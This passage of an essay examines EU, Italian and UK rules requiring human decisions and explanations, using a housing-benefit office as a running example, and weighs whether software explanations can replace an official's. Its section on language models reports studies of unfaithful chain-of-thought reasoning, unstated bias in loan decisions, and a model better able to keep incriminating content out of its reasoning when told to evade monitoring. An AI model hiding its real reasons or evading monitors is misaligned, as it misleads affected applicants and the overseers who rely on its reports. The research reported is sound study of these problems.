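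Article 11 does not apply to workers who count as business users under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms. Business users are those who offer goods or services to consumers through a platform in a commercial or professional capacity. The earlier regulation has its own rules on giving reasons when a platform suspends a business user.

The Italian decree connects the explanation to a human more directly. Under Article 41(3), a worker can ask for an intelligible explanation of a decision about them, including any influence AI had on it and the main parameters the employer considered. Commentators describe the human's part in different ways. One briefing in the National Law Review says a natural person (a human being, not a company) must provide the explanation. The briefing that gives the decree's starting date says the employee obtains it "through human intervention", and Legal 500's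 *IA E Lavoro* (2026) uses an Italian phrase with much the same meaning.

The difference could matter in a dispute. If a person has to provide the explanation, an employee can expect someone who understands the decision and can answer a follow-up question. If human intervention is enough, an employer might argue that a personnel officer intervened by checking a letter that software had drafted and sending it on. The employee would then have an explanation but might have nobody to question about it.

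In Avvenire's *Intelligenza artificiale e obblighi aziendali* (2026), the lawyer Ugo Ettore Di Stefano takes Article 41(3) to mean that the worker can ask a contact in the company to explain the reasons. He thinks this works much like the Directive's rule on contact persons. The contact could be the manager who took the decision, but would more often be someone in the personnel department. According to the same Avvenire article, it is unclear whether a rejected job applicant has this right, because the decree gives it to "the worker".

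Dagnino sees Article 41(3) as an early version of the AI Act's right to an explanation. It also removes any doubt that the right covers AI that only assists with a decision about work. An employer therefore owes an explanation even when a manager makes the decision herself, and the explanation has to distinguish the system's contribution from hers. Someone who had only the system's output would find that difficult.

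Breaching the right to an explanation in Article 41(3) carries a weaker penalty than leaving the decision to software. The decree voids decisions that breach the rule on human decisions, but it does not void a decision because the explanation is missing. Employers may instead be fined for breaching the right to an explanation, according to Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And Work* (2026).

### A person who takes the decision

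Under Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, or any decision of equivalent detriment, "shall be taken by a human being". The rule covers self-employed couriers as well as employees and has no exception for contractual necessity or consent.

The list does not mention a refusal to pay for work, but Article 11 includes it among the decisions for which the platform must give written reasons. If the software refuses to pay a courier for a single delivery, the platform could argue that this is less serious than a suspension and that no human had to make the decision. It would still have to give him written reasons and a contact person. On this reading, EU law allows software to make some decisions as long as a human is available to explain them.

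As the argument from knowledge implies, that arrangement works only when the facts are undisputed. If the courier says the restaurant was closed and has a photograph to prove it, someone has to consider the photograph before there is anything to explain.

A directive does not normally bind private companies by itself. Member states must turn it into national law by 2 December 2026. A platform should check the national rules in each country where its couriers work, because legislators can add to the directive's minimum requirements. For breaches of Articles 7 to 11 that concern data protection, authorities can fine platforms up to the GDPR's higher ceiling of 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

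Article 41(1) of the Italian decree covers more kinds of decision than the Directive but fewer kinds of worker. Where an employer uses AI, a human must make the final decision on establishing, changing or ending an employment relationship, disciplinary measures and performance assessments. Dagnino notes that the rule binds only employers, not businesses that engage self-employed workers. A self-employed courier in Italy would therefore need the Directive's protection, while a warehouse employee could rely on the decree.

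The rule changes the law mainly by closing an exception. As Dagnino explains, the GDPR already restricted fully automated decisions about employees, but an employer could try to argue that one was necessary for the employment contract. Employers can no longer use that argument for the decisions on the Italian list. According to the lawyers who have written about the decree, employers cannot rely on consent either, even if an employee has signed a form agreeing to automated assessments.

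He is more critical of the drafting. The decree uses two terms, *decisione finale* and *decisione definitiva*, which English speakers would probably both translate as "final decision". He fears that employers will use the difference between them to avoid the ban. For example, an employer might claim that an automated performance ranking was only a preliminary stage, even though a manager dismissed the ten lowest-ranked people without looking any further. The decree itself treats screening job candidates as something other than a final decision.

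A decision that breaks Article 41(1) is void. A dismissed employee has to show only that no person with real authority took the decision, not that the software was wrong about her. An employer who had good reasons for the dismissal could still lose the case if the process left no evidence of human judgement. The National Law Review briefing therefore advises employers to document the part each person actually played.

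That consequence gives Italian employers a stronger incentive to keep records than a fine would. They will want evidence that a manager made the decision, such as her name, the time she spent and any changes she made to the recommendation. Those records could prove human involvement without including the reason the manager rejected the employee's account of events.

### How close the wording comes to the criterion

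None of these provisions expressly requires the person who explains a decision to be the person who examined the file, but several of them nearly require this when they apply together.

The Platform Work Directive comes closest. A human must decide to suspend the courier, and the platform must send him a written statement of the reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. The statement should give the reasons of the person who decided, so that person must have formed them before the courier lost access to his account. This rules out after-the-fact justification much as the criterion does. The contact person can then explain the decision from the statement and any notes.

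The Directive does not specify what evidence the human must look at. A manager might see a fraud score and a one-line summary, click to confirm the suspension and send a statement that the courier's reports had matched a pattern of fraud. A court might find that she had not really taken the decision, but the courier would have to argue this from the words "taken by a human being". The case is simpler under the criterion because she has not examined the file.

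The Italian wording is somewhat more useful to an employee because it requires the person who decides to have effective and autonomous decision-making power. The National Law Review briefing takes this to mean that, in practice, the decision-maker should be able to assess the information underlying the output, consider individual circumstances and depart from the recommendation. A manager who sees only a score could hardly do that. However, the briefing is a law firm's compliance advice, and an Italian court might accept less.

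The law can also require a person where the criterion does not. Suppose a platform requires couriers to hold a driving licence, and one courier's licence has expired. He does not dispute the date, so the criterion would allow the software to suspend him without a reviewer. Article 10(5) does not allow this, because it covers every suspension. The platform must assign a person to this step, even though that person may have nothing to add to the explanation.

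If the housing office is in an EU country, it faces the opposite problem. For the 4,000 refusals under the income rule, it would have to give reasons and probably let people reach an official afterwards, which is roughly what the criterion would require if the facts are undisputed. For the 2,000 hardship and disputed applications, the general EU rules would require little more than that, as long as national law authorised the automation and provided safeguards. The criterion would require an official to be involved before any of these applications was refused.

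The payment stops show how much depends on which law applies. A courier is entitled to a human decision before a platform suspends his account. A tenant who loses her housing payment because a risk model flagged her could lose her home, but she may have no comparable right under the general EU rules. Her national law may give her one. If it does not, the office can stop her payment first and find an official to explain it later. The criterion would then be the office's only reason to have someone read her file beforehand.

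## Listing the steps and finding the one that settles the outcome

If the housing office wants an official to read a tenant's file before her payment stops, it has to know which step stops the payment. A chart of the process may not make this clear. Such charts often have a box near the end labeled "decision" with an official's job title next to it, but an earlier step may already have left the official with nothing to decide.

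It is safer to list every step, including those that look like preparation, and to record each step's input, its output, who or what acts on that output, and what changes for the affected person. The organisation should then ask whether, after each step, a person could still realistically reach a different result before the result takes effect. The first step for which the answer is no settles the outcome.

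The word "realistically" excludes powers that people formally have but can't use. An official can reverse a recommended refusal only if the case reaches her, she can see the evidence, and she has the time and authority to disagree. A clerk who reopens a case after a telephone call does not count, because by then the applicant has gone without the money.

Past cases can help check the answers. If managers believe that officials often depart from a score, they can count how many low-scoring applicants succeeded last year. If almost none did, the managers should find out what the officials looked at, because the score may be settling the outcome, or the officials may have considered each case and agreed with the score.

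*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. A designer can use these functions to make sure the list of steps is complete, and can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

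The housing software performed all four functions on the application from the woman whose wages were late, from reading her income to sending the refusal. A chart with a single box for "income check" would not show that the problem began with the first function, when the software collected a figure but not her letter.

The model has a different purpose from the criterion. Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design mainly by how it affects the performance of the people who work with the machine, and secondarily by factors such as reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions. Their categories also don't show which step settles the outcome. Even gathering information can settle it, because an official who receives only an income figure cannot weigh a letter she has never seen.

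### A credit score that counted as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit information company, compares people with others who have similar characteristics to predict whether they will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but it would not reveal which factors it used or how much each counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

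The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) took a different view in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low, so the score in effect settled the outcome even if someone at the bank signed the refusal.

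The CJEU was also concerned about who could explain the result. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ the information the GDPR requires about the logic of automated decisions. The lender might have owed it to her, but would generally have been unable to provide it because it had only the score. The housing clerk on the telephone has much the same difficulty, since in both cases the person the applicant can reach acts after the step that determined the result and does not know what happened there.

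The ruling depends on the finding that the score played a determining role, so not every score counts as a decision. A bank that read each applicant's papers and regularly lent to people with low scores would be in a different position, even if it bought the same scores from the same company.

Shortly before the judgment, *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* (Davis and Schwemer, 2023) argued for a broad reading of "decision". It acknowledged the objection that the word "solely" in Article 22 would seem pointless if every output that fed into a human decision also counted as a decision. The Court's approach partly meets this objection, because an output that a person merely considers along with other evidence still falls outside the rule.

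A hypothetical program in the same paper is a borderline case. It finds similar past cases to help an official decide consistently whether someone should receive a welfare benefit. The program influences her, but she could still realistically reach a different result if she reads the file and can search for other cases herself. That is much less certain if she has ten minutes and sees only three earlier refusals.

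### Sorting that determines who gets a person's attention

OQ's lender received her application, but in some processes automated sorting determines whether a person looks at an application at all. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, a 2021 article by Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, analyses such processes. According to Mireille Hildebrandt's review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, one of their points is that an organisation can add human input to a process as a whole while some people's cases still receive none. The housing office could truthfully state that officials consider hardship requests, but this would not have helped the woman, because the software never passed her request to an official.

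They also argue that the law focuses mainly on the final decision, although earlier automated steps shape the options of whoever makes it. Suppose software picks five tenants from a list of sixty, and an official has to choose which of the five should receive an emergency grant. She may read all five files carefully and explain her choice well, but she cannot tell the other fifty-five why they missed out.

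According to Jotwell, Binns and Veale also worry that laws confined to data-driven systems would miss simple programs that only follow fixed rules. An organisation's list should therefore include its spreadsheets, form fields and filters as well as anything a supplier sells as AI.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found this kind of sorting in recruitment. Its March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*, draws on evidence from more than thirty employers who spoke to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. The ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

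The ICO chapter *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a tool that grades job candidates red, amber or green. The manager using it can open everyone's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice she gives the green candidates proper consideration, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked to make each one.

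An employer therefore has to determine separately, for each group of candidates the software creates, whether a later person settles the outcome. The manager may settle it for a green candidate, but the score has already settled it for a red one.

The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 trainee posts. A manager who spent ten minutes on each (an invented figure) would need more than 1,600 hours. Employers mostly use the tools early, before candidates have any direct contact with a person, because they do not have that time.

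The regulator did not carry out an audit, name employers or products, or examine what happened to the candidates. Its report is good evidence that employers misjudge their own processes, but it cannot show how many suitable people lost a job because of a low score.

The regulator also does not count it as human involvement in the result when an employer's managers choose the qualities that the tool looks for, because they do so long before any particular candidate applies. The same reasoning applies to the officials who set the housing office's income limit. They are responsible for the limit, but they could not have considered the woman's letter when they set it.

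The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* works through a hiring process stage by stage, much as this procedure requires. Software rejects everyone below a pass mark, which is an automated decision, and ranks the rest. A manager interviews the top candidates and rejects the others without considering every application. These rejections are also automated decisions, even though a person sends them. The manager's decision to appoint or reject someone after meeting them face to face is not solely automated.

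The ICO treats yes-or-no screening questions differently. If a candidate answers that she lacks a compulsory qualification, the software rejects her, but the ICO does not consider this an automated decision because the software only carries out an instruction that a person set in advance. In the ICO's view, a decision requires some consideration or analysis.

That may be a sensible limit for a legal rule, but the screening question should still go on the organisation's list. Nobody will look at the rejected candidate's application again, even though she may have misread the question or hold a foreign qualification that the employer would have accepted. If the housing office were in the UK, it might likewise argue that its income check only enforces a fixed limit and so decides nothing. The woman could reply that the software first had to work out her income from a bank statement, and got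 it wrong.

### Italy's exclusion of candidate screening

Italy's new decree on AI at work draws the line elsewhere. It reserves final decisions about employment for a human, but according to the National Law Review briefing, searching for and selecting candidates does not count as a final hiring decision, even when a candidate gets no further. Under this rule, an employer can let software reject 9,900 of 10,000 applicants, provided that a person makes the final choice among the remaining hundred.

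The main argument for the exclusion, which Dagnino calls a pragmatic choice, is that screening is one of the biggest uses of AI in employment and early adopters often run it without human involvement. Legislators added the exclusion after parliament had examined the draft, in response to requests made during its inquiries. European data protection authorities had also suggested in 2018 that the GDPR's exceptions for automated decisions might apply to recruitment.

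He objects that a candidate loses the same job whether the employer excludes her at the first stage or the last. He also asks where the last stage begins. An employer might let software reduce the field to two people and then have a manager choose between them on the software's recommendation. The manager would make the final decision, but the software would already have eliminated almost everyone who applied.

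The objection is right about which step settles the outcome. Nobody will reconsider the candidates the software has screened out, so the screening settles their cases, whatever it is called in the decree. The practical argument is about a separate question, whether an employer can afford to put a person at that step. An employer can accept that argument and still record that software makes most of its rejections.

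The difference between Italy and the UK is also fairly small. The ICO does not require a person at the screening stage either. Employers can meaningfully involve a person for every candidate, or let the software decide and provide the legal safeguards. In Italy, the exclusion applies only to the decree's own rule. An employer that screens by software still has to comply with the GDPR, and after the SCHUFA ruling it would find it harder to argue that an early rejection was only preparatory.

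### The housing office, step by step

The office's list might look like the one below. It adds two invented details: the software passes an application to an official only if it cannot find a usable income figure, and an official reviews each flagged claim about three weeks after the payment stops.

| Step and function | Input | Output | Who or what acts on it | What changes for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
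| Read the income (gathering) | Bank statement | Income figure, or none | Sorting software | Nothing yet |
| Sort the application (analysing) | Income figure, or none | Route to the income rule or to an official | Software or an official | Nothing she can see, but only an official would read her letter |
| Apply the income rule (selecting) | Income figure and limit | Grant or refusal | Letter and payment software | Nothing yet |
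| Consider hardship or a disputed fact (analysing and selecting) | File | Grant or refusal | Letter and payment software | Nothing yet |
| Send the result (carrying out) | Grant or refusal | Letter and any payment | The applicant and her bank | She receives the money or learns that she will not |
| Score the claim for risk (analysing) | Data about the claim | Flag, or none | Payment software | Nothing yet |
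| Stop a flagged payment (selecting and carrying out) | Flag | Stopped payment | The tenant's bank | Her next rent money does not arrive |
| Review a flagged claim (analysing and selecting) | File | Decision to resume or end payments | Payment software | Payments start again or end for good |

The income rule settles the outcome for an applicant whose income is above the limit and who does not dispute it, but the sorting step settled the outcome for the woman with the late wages. Once the software had found a figure, her application could no longer reach anyone who would read the letter, and it was refused automatically.

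The office might respond to her complaint by having an official approve every refusal before it goes out. But an official who saw only the income figure and the limit would approve this refusal too, because the figure was above the limit. The official would need the letter to reach a different result. The office could give the official the whole file, or change the sorting step so that any application with a hardship request goes to an official.

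The agency should also test its list of steps against real applications, because staff tend to describe how they designed a process rather than how it runs. An official could trace each of fifty recent refusals back to the last point at which someone could have granted the payment. Reading the letters in those files would also show roughly how many hardship requests the software had misrouted.

Payment stops need separate treatment because they affect the tenant before an official reviews her claim. The model flags the claim, and the payment software stops her money the same night. Three weeks later an official reads the file and decides whether the claim is genuine, which settles whether she keeps her housing support. The official may well disagree with the model, but if her rent was due in the second week, she has already missed it, and a later payment can't change that.

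The flag alone causes a delay, which is itself an adverse decision, even though the office may regard the flag as only a request for an official to take a look. A health care example in the ICO's *What is ADM* supports this view. A system predicts patients' risk levels and uses them to triage the patients, and the regulator treats this as automated decision-making if no person is meaningfully involved. The housing flag does more than triage, which only puts patients in order and leaves their treatment to be decided later, because it takes money away while the tenant waits.

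Each year up to 1,000 tenants may have their payments stopped before anyone has read their files. A tenant who telephones in the first week can learn that the model flagged her claim, but no official has yet formed a view of it. The office would have an official's reasons for the stop only if an official read the file after the model flagged the claim and before the software stopped the payments.

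## Judging whether a machine's explanation could replace a person's

If officials read every flagged tenant's file before stopping her payment, they would do up to 1,000 readings a year. The housing office could avoid that work and still satisfy the criterion if its software could explain each stop as well as an official could. Whether it can depends largely on how the software reaches its results, which differs greatly between a fixed rule, a statistical model and a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own).

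A machine's explanation can replace a person's only if it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the result. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the result, and unsound if it cites something that did not. If a program refused the woman with the late wages because of her spelling but told her that her payslips were unconvincing, its explanation would be both incomplete and unsound.

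### Fixed rules

A program that applies a fixed rule can print the rule and the facts it used. The woman's refusal might read: "Income recorded for June: 4,800 euros. Limit: 1,900 euros. Result: refused." If the program also printed the source of the income figure, a single payment from her employer on 3 June, she would see that it had counted four months' wages as one month's.

An official could hardly give a better account of what happened than this printout. It doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and a colleague can check it by hand. But it is reliable only if the program writes the explanation from the same rule and figures it used for the decision. Offices often keep the wording of their letters separate from the program. If this office raised the limit in the program but not in the letter template, it would send out clear but incorrect explanations.

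The printout also covers only what the program took in, so it still could not answer the woman's letter.

### Statistical models

The risk model that flags claims is harder to explain. It has learned from past cases which details tend to accompany false claims, and it may combine hundreds of them in a way nobody can state as a rule. The office therefore needs a separate method to explain a score. Two common ones are feature attribution, which divides a score among the details that produced it, and counterfactual explanation, which identifies what different details would have changed the result.

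For example, a small invented model starts every claim at 20 points, adds 10 for each change of address in the past two years, and adds 5 for every 100 euros of unexplained income. It flags any claim that reaches 60 points.

| | Average claim | One tenant's claim | Points for each unit | Contribution to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of address | 1 | 2 | 10 | +10 |
| Unexplained income, in hundreds of euros | 2 | 6 | 5 | +20 |
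| Score | 40 | 70 | | +30 |

Feature attribution compares the tenant's claim with the average one. Her score is 30 points higher, and the method assigns 10 of those points to her moves and 20 to her income. Real models are rarely this simple. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the popular tools LIME and SHAP fit a simple model that predicts how the complicated one behaves around a particular case, and that both assume the contributions add up.

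The explanation depends on whom the tenant is compared with. Suppose the office compared her with people leaving temporary accommodation, who have moved three times on average and have the same 200 euros of unexplained income. Their average score is 60. Her moves now subtract 10 points and her income adds 20. Both sets of numbers are correct, but moving house raised her score under the first comparison and lowered it under the second.

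Attribution can also fail to show that some details matter only in combination. Suppose the model added a further 12 points to claims with at least two moves and at least 500 euros of unexplained income. SHAP, using the average claim as the comparison, would attribute 6 points to each detail. One move fewer would have spared the tenant all 12 points, but she might conclude from the attribution that it would have spared her only 6.

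Using a counterfactual explanation of the original model, the office could tell her that she would have avoided the flag if she had had less than 400 euros of unexplained income, or if she had not moved. Both are true, so the office would have to choose which to send. The first is more useful to her because she can look for a document that accounts for the money but cannot undo a move. The EU's Court of Justice suggested counterfactual explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

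Neither method can show that 600 euros is the right figure, or that unexplained income is a fair reason to suspect someone. The methods also can't show what the office thinks the tenant did, because the model only matched her claim to earlier false ones and there is no accusation to uncover. An official who had read the file could tell her that the office suspects she still works for an employer she said she had left, and she could answer that.

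Organisations may want a language model to turn these numbers into a readable letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested this on four datasets, including credit and personnel data. Every model copied at least 90 per cent of the applicants' details correctly on every dataset. But the two small models correctly stated whether a detail had raised or lowered the score only 71 to 76 per cent of the time. The most expensive models were the most faithful, so an office that chose a cheap one might get the direction of any given detail wrong for about a quarter of its readers.

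### Reasons written by a language model

Unlike the housing office's present software, a language model could also read the woman's letter, compare it with the payslips, apply the hardship clause and write a page of reasons that she would find courteous and relevant. This is the most serious challenge to the criterion. Whether the model's explanation could replace a person's depends on whether those reasons played any part in the refusal.

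Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven language models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They made pairs of applications that differed in one respect and compared the models' decisions. They then checked whether that difference appeared as a reason in the models' chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. They counted an influence as unstated if it appeared as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision had changed.

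In the loan test, which used 2,500 synthetic applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than others. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it judged the debts too high in one and outweighed by a good credit record in the other. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points. At the higher rate, a housing office using the model would grant about 44 more payments per 1,000 formal letters than per 1,000 informal ones, and its explanations might never mention tone.

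These average shifts are small, and most applicants would have received the same decision either way. Arcuschin and colleagues also caution that some unstated factors may be legitimate and that their automated edits may have changed more than they intended. But a refused applicant cannot tell from the reasons she is given whether her case was affected.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, added hints that pointed to an answer, and counted how often a model whose answer had changed acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. A rougher keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers, which are normally all an applicant would receive.

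Researchers disagree about how to score such tests. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and that mentioning one does not prove it had any influence. In related work, Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates almost 13 percentage points apart. The exact percentages therefore deserve less weight than the finding that models differ so much.

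*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) removed the concepts that medical models had cited, to check whether the models' answers depended on them. Only 19.2 per cent of the cited symptoms had driven the answer. The figure was highest for anatomy, at 31.8 per cent.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, supplied the fact that a model had called missing when it rejected a candidate. In one group of three models, adding the fact moved the choice towards the rejected candidate more than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did (an odds ratio of 3.57). Three other models showed no reliable effect. In an earlier trial, about 32 per cent of the specific rejections called a fact missing when it was already in the profile. Caseworkers would recognise this mistake, which is like refusing someone for failing to send a document that is in the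 file. The models were small, and the candidates were films and people from an encyclopaedia-style dataset, so the error rate for benefit claims could be very different.

Counterfactuals are no safer when a language model writes its own. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease, then state what change would have reversed each prediction. The suggested change usually worked but was far larger than necessary. When asked how to get a house above 1.5 million dollars, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the average share of suggestions that worked on the income data fell from 97 to 36 per cent. A tenant who followed such advice might chase documents she did not need, or send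 what the letter asked for and be refused again.

### The evidence in favour of language models

The 2026 paper that describes LIME and SHAP makes the best case for models' explanations of themselves. It tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two respects. A second model received the first model's answer to one case and predicted the first model's answer to the other, with and without the explanation. A faithful explanation should have improved the prediction.

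They measured the improvement as a share of what was possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If accuracy rose from 80 to 86 per cent, for example, the explanation would have removed 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. The actual gains ran from 11 to 36.5 per cent. A model's explanation of its own answer was also more useful, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, than an explanation by another model that had given the same answer. The explanations therefore contain some information about how the models decide.

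However, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the second case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave a principle of not intervening as its reason. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Mayne and colleagues say their measure is an average and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst cases. It may not give enough to someone who has lost her rent money either, because she needs to know about one decision.

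Developers may be able to train models to explain themselves more faithfully. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) found that models got better at mentioning the factors that had influenced them, and leaving out those that had not, when they were rewarded for doing so. Most of the models in these experiments are no longer the newest, but newer models do not necessarily write more revealing reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model's monitorability, roughly how much an observer can learn about its behaviour from its chain of thought, was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the accompanying model card as calling the decrease "substantial".

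OpenAI found Astra better able to control what appeared in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. This evidence came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. The company also found Astra less likely overall to break safety and security restrictions. Although these findings were not about benefit decisions, they do mean that a housing office should test a new model's reasons afresh instead of assuming they have improved along with everything else.

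### People's accounts of their own reasons

Officials do not have perfect access to their own reasons either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct insight into their higher mental processes. In their best-known example, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none gave its position as a reason.

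In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants often failed to notice and explained a choice they had not made. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, these explanations were much like genuine ones in emotion, detail and confidence, and interviews afterwards suggested that participants had not simply been too polite to object. Members of the same team later switched samples of jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the switches. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* has since extended the method to money.

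Philosophers disagree about how to interpret these experiments. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual sceptical interpretation of the stocking study is wrong about what introspection is supposed to report. The tasks were also trivial. Choosing between two jams takes seconds and leaves no record, whereas an official who refuses a hardship claim has a file, a clause to apply and time to write. If she records that two payslips show different employers, a colleague can check the file.

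Even so, the experiments rule out defending the criterion by arguing that only an official can explain a decision because she can look into her own mind and a machine cannot. Like the language models, she may leave out what swayed her, including the tone of a letter. The case for her has to rest on what she did with the evidence before deciding, and on whether others can check it.

### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

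Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent people are. An official justifies a decision by describing her goals, beliefs and reasons, and nobody expects her to explain what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues think people should accept the same kind of justification for software's decisions, without an account of its internal workings.

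Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that, in two kinds of situation, algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people do. They also discuss the consequences for fields such as automated transport.

Zerilli and colleagues are right about what the woman needs. A list of the model's internal weights would be as useless to her as a scan of an official's brain. But their argument is weaker as a reason to trust the software's own account. An official's stated reasons are useful because other people have long experience of how officials reason and go wrong, and can question them. A language model can produce similar sentences, but people understand much less about how it does so.

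Scale is another reason to ask more of a model than of an official. An official who unknowingly marks down informal letters affects only her own cases, and a colleague with different habits may decide the next one. A single model with the same tendency would mark down informal letters across all 2,000 hardship and disputed applications. That justifies testing the model more, but not giving each applicant a longer explanation.

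### Comparing drafts blind

Olsen and colleagues propose an "administrative Turing test" to check whether a machine can meet the legal standard for officials' explanations. The name refers to Alan Turing's suggestion that a machine could count as thinking if a judge could not tell its written answers from a person's. An official and a program each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official receives both without knowing which is which, picks the more convincing one and finalises it. The authority then uses the finished decisions to keep the program up to date.

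In their example of the Danish parent with a sick child, the official's draft and the program's draft might both connect the diagnosis to the word "serious" in the statute. If the program's draft does this better, they see no reason to prefer the official's. The human drafts also keep the system from just repeating old decisions. Doctors may come to understand an illness differently, and a program that learned only from past cases would miss the change.

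The comparison is a good test of whether a draft is legally adequate but not of whether it is faithful, because a senior official who reads two persuasive pages cannot see what produced either of them. Fluent writing would help the program in the comparison, and so would citing facts that sound relevant but had no influence on the decision.

This matters less than it might seem, because the proposal keeps a person between the program's output and its effect. If the senior official reads the file, weighs the letter and adopts the program's wording as her own reasons, it doesn't matter where the wording came from. If she reads only the drafts, she can tell the woman only which one was better written. The test therefore can't show that the office could do without her. It also requires two drafts and a senior official for each case, so an office would probably have to confine it to a sample.

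### What affected people think

People's reactions depend on the kind of decision. *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018) reports an online experiment in which participants were told about managerial decisions made by either a person or an algorithm. They found the two equally fair and trustworthy when the task seemed to need mechanical skills. When it seemed to need human skills, they found the algorithm less fair, partly because they thought it lacked intuition and could not make subjective judgements. On that evidence, applicants might accept a machine's answer about the income limit but resent one about hardship.

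*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) compared several styles of explanation for automated decisions such as loans and insurance quotes. The style affected whether people thought a decision was just, but mainly when they could compare several styles. People who saw only one style reacted more to the situation itself. The paper concluded that there may be no best way to explain an algorithmic decision. A real applicant usually gets one letter, so rewording it may do little to make her feel fairly treated.

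Both studies predate the current language models, and their participants judged scenarios rather than decisions about their own rent money. The studies also measured perceived fairness, and an applicant may well be happier with a warm, specific and false explanation than with a curt and accurate one. The office should therefore not use satisfaction surveys to decide whether software can replace an official.

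### What a machine's record can supply

A good machine record is better than an official's memory in several ways. It can preserve the exact figures, the document each came from, the version of the rule or model in force that day, and whether the woman's letter reached the program at all. The clerk on the telephone would have needed only that last entry to see what had gone wrong.

The office has to save this material when the software produces the output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different outputs and different explanations when run twice on the same input. If the clerk asked the model a week later why it had refused the woman, it might generate a new refusal and give the reasoning for that one. This would be an after-the-fact justification, much like the one he would give if he opened the file himself during her call.

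The office can also run the software again on the same application without the letter, or with the payslips altered, and repeat this often enough to allow for random variation. It cannot test an official this way, because an official who has read the letter cannot forget it and decide again. If 100 hardship applications get the same answers with and without their letters, the sentences about "carefully considering your circumstances" are false.

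The record cannot contain evidence the software never received, such as the employer's answer to a question nobody asked. It also cannot show what the hardship clause should cover, such as whether late wages count, because someone with authority has to decide that.

For the hardship step, the experiments so far do not justify treating a language model's stated reasons in a single case as the reasons for the result. If an office's own tests showed that the stated reasons reliably predicted which facts would change the outcome, it would have a much weaker argument for putting an official there because an official would know the reasons for the result. Officials would still need to decide the questions that the clause leaves open, but they might be able to decide them once for many applicants instead of separately in every file.

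## Sorting each step: automate, assist or leave to a person

The housing office now has a list of its steps and knows roughly which results its software can explain. It can choose a setting for each step by asking four questions in order.

1. Does the step change an identified person's position, or settle a later result that will?
2. Is the result adverse to anyone, or might someone contest it later?
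3. Do a rule and the recorded facts state the whole reason, or does someone have to weigh evidence, credibility or hardship?
4. Could a person examine the file afterwards and still explain the result truthfully, or would the harm be done by then?

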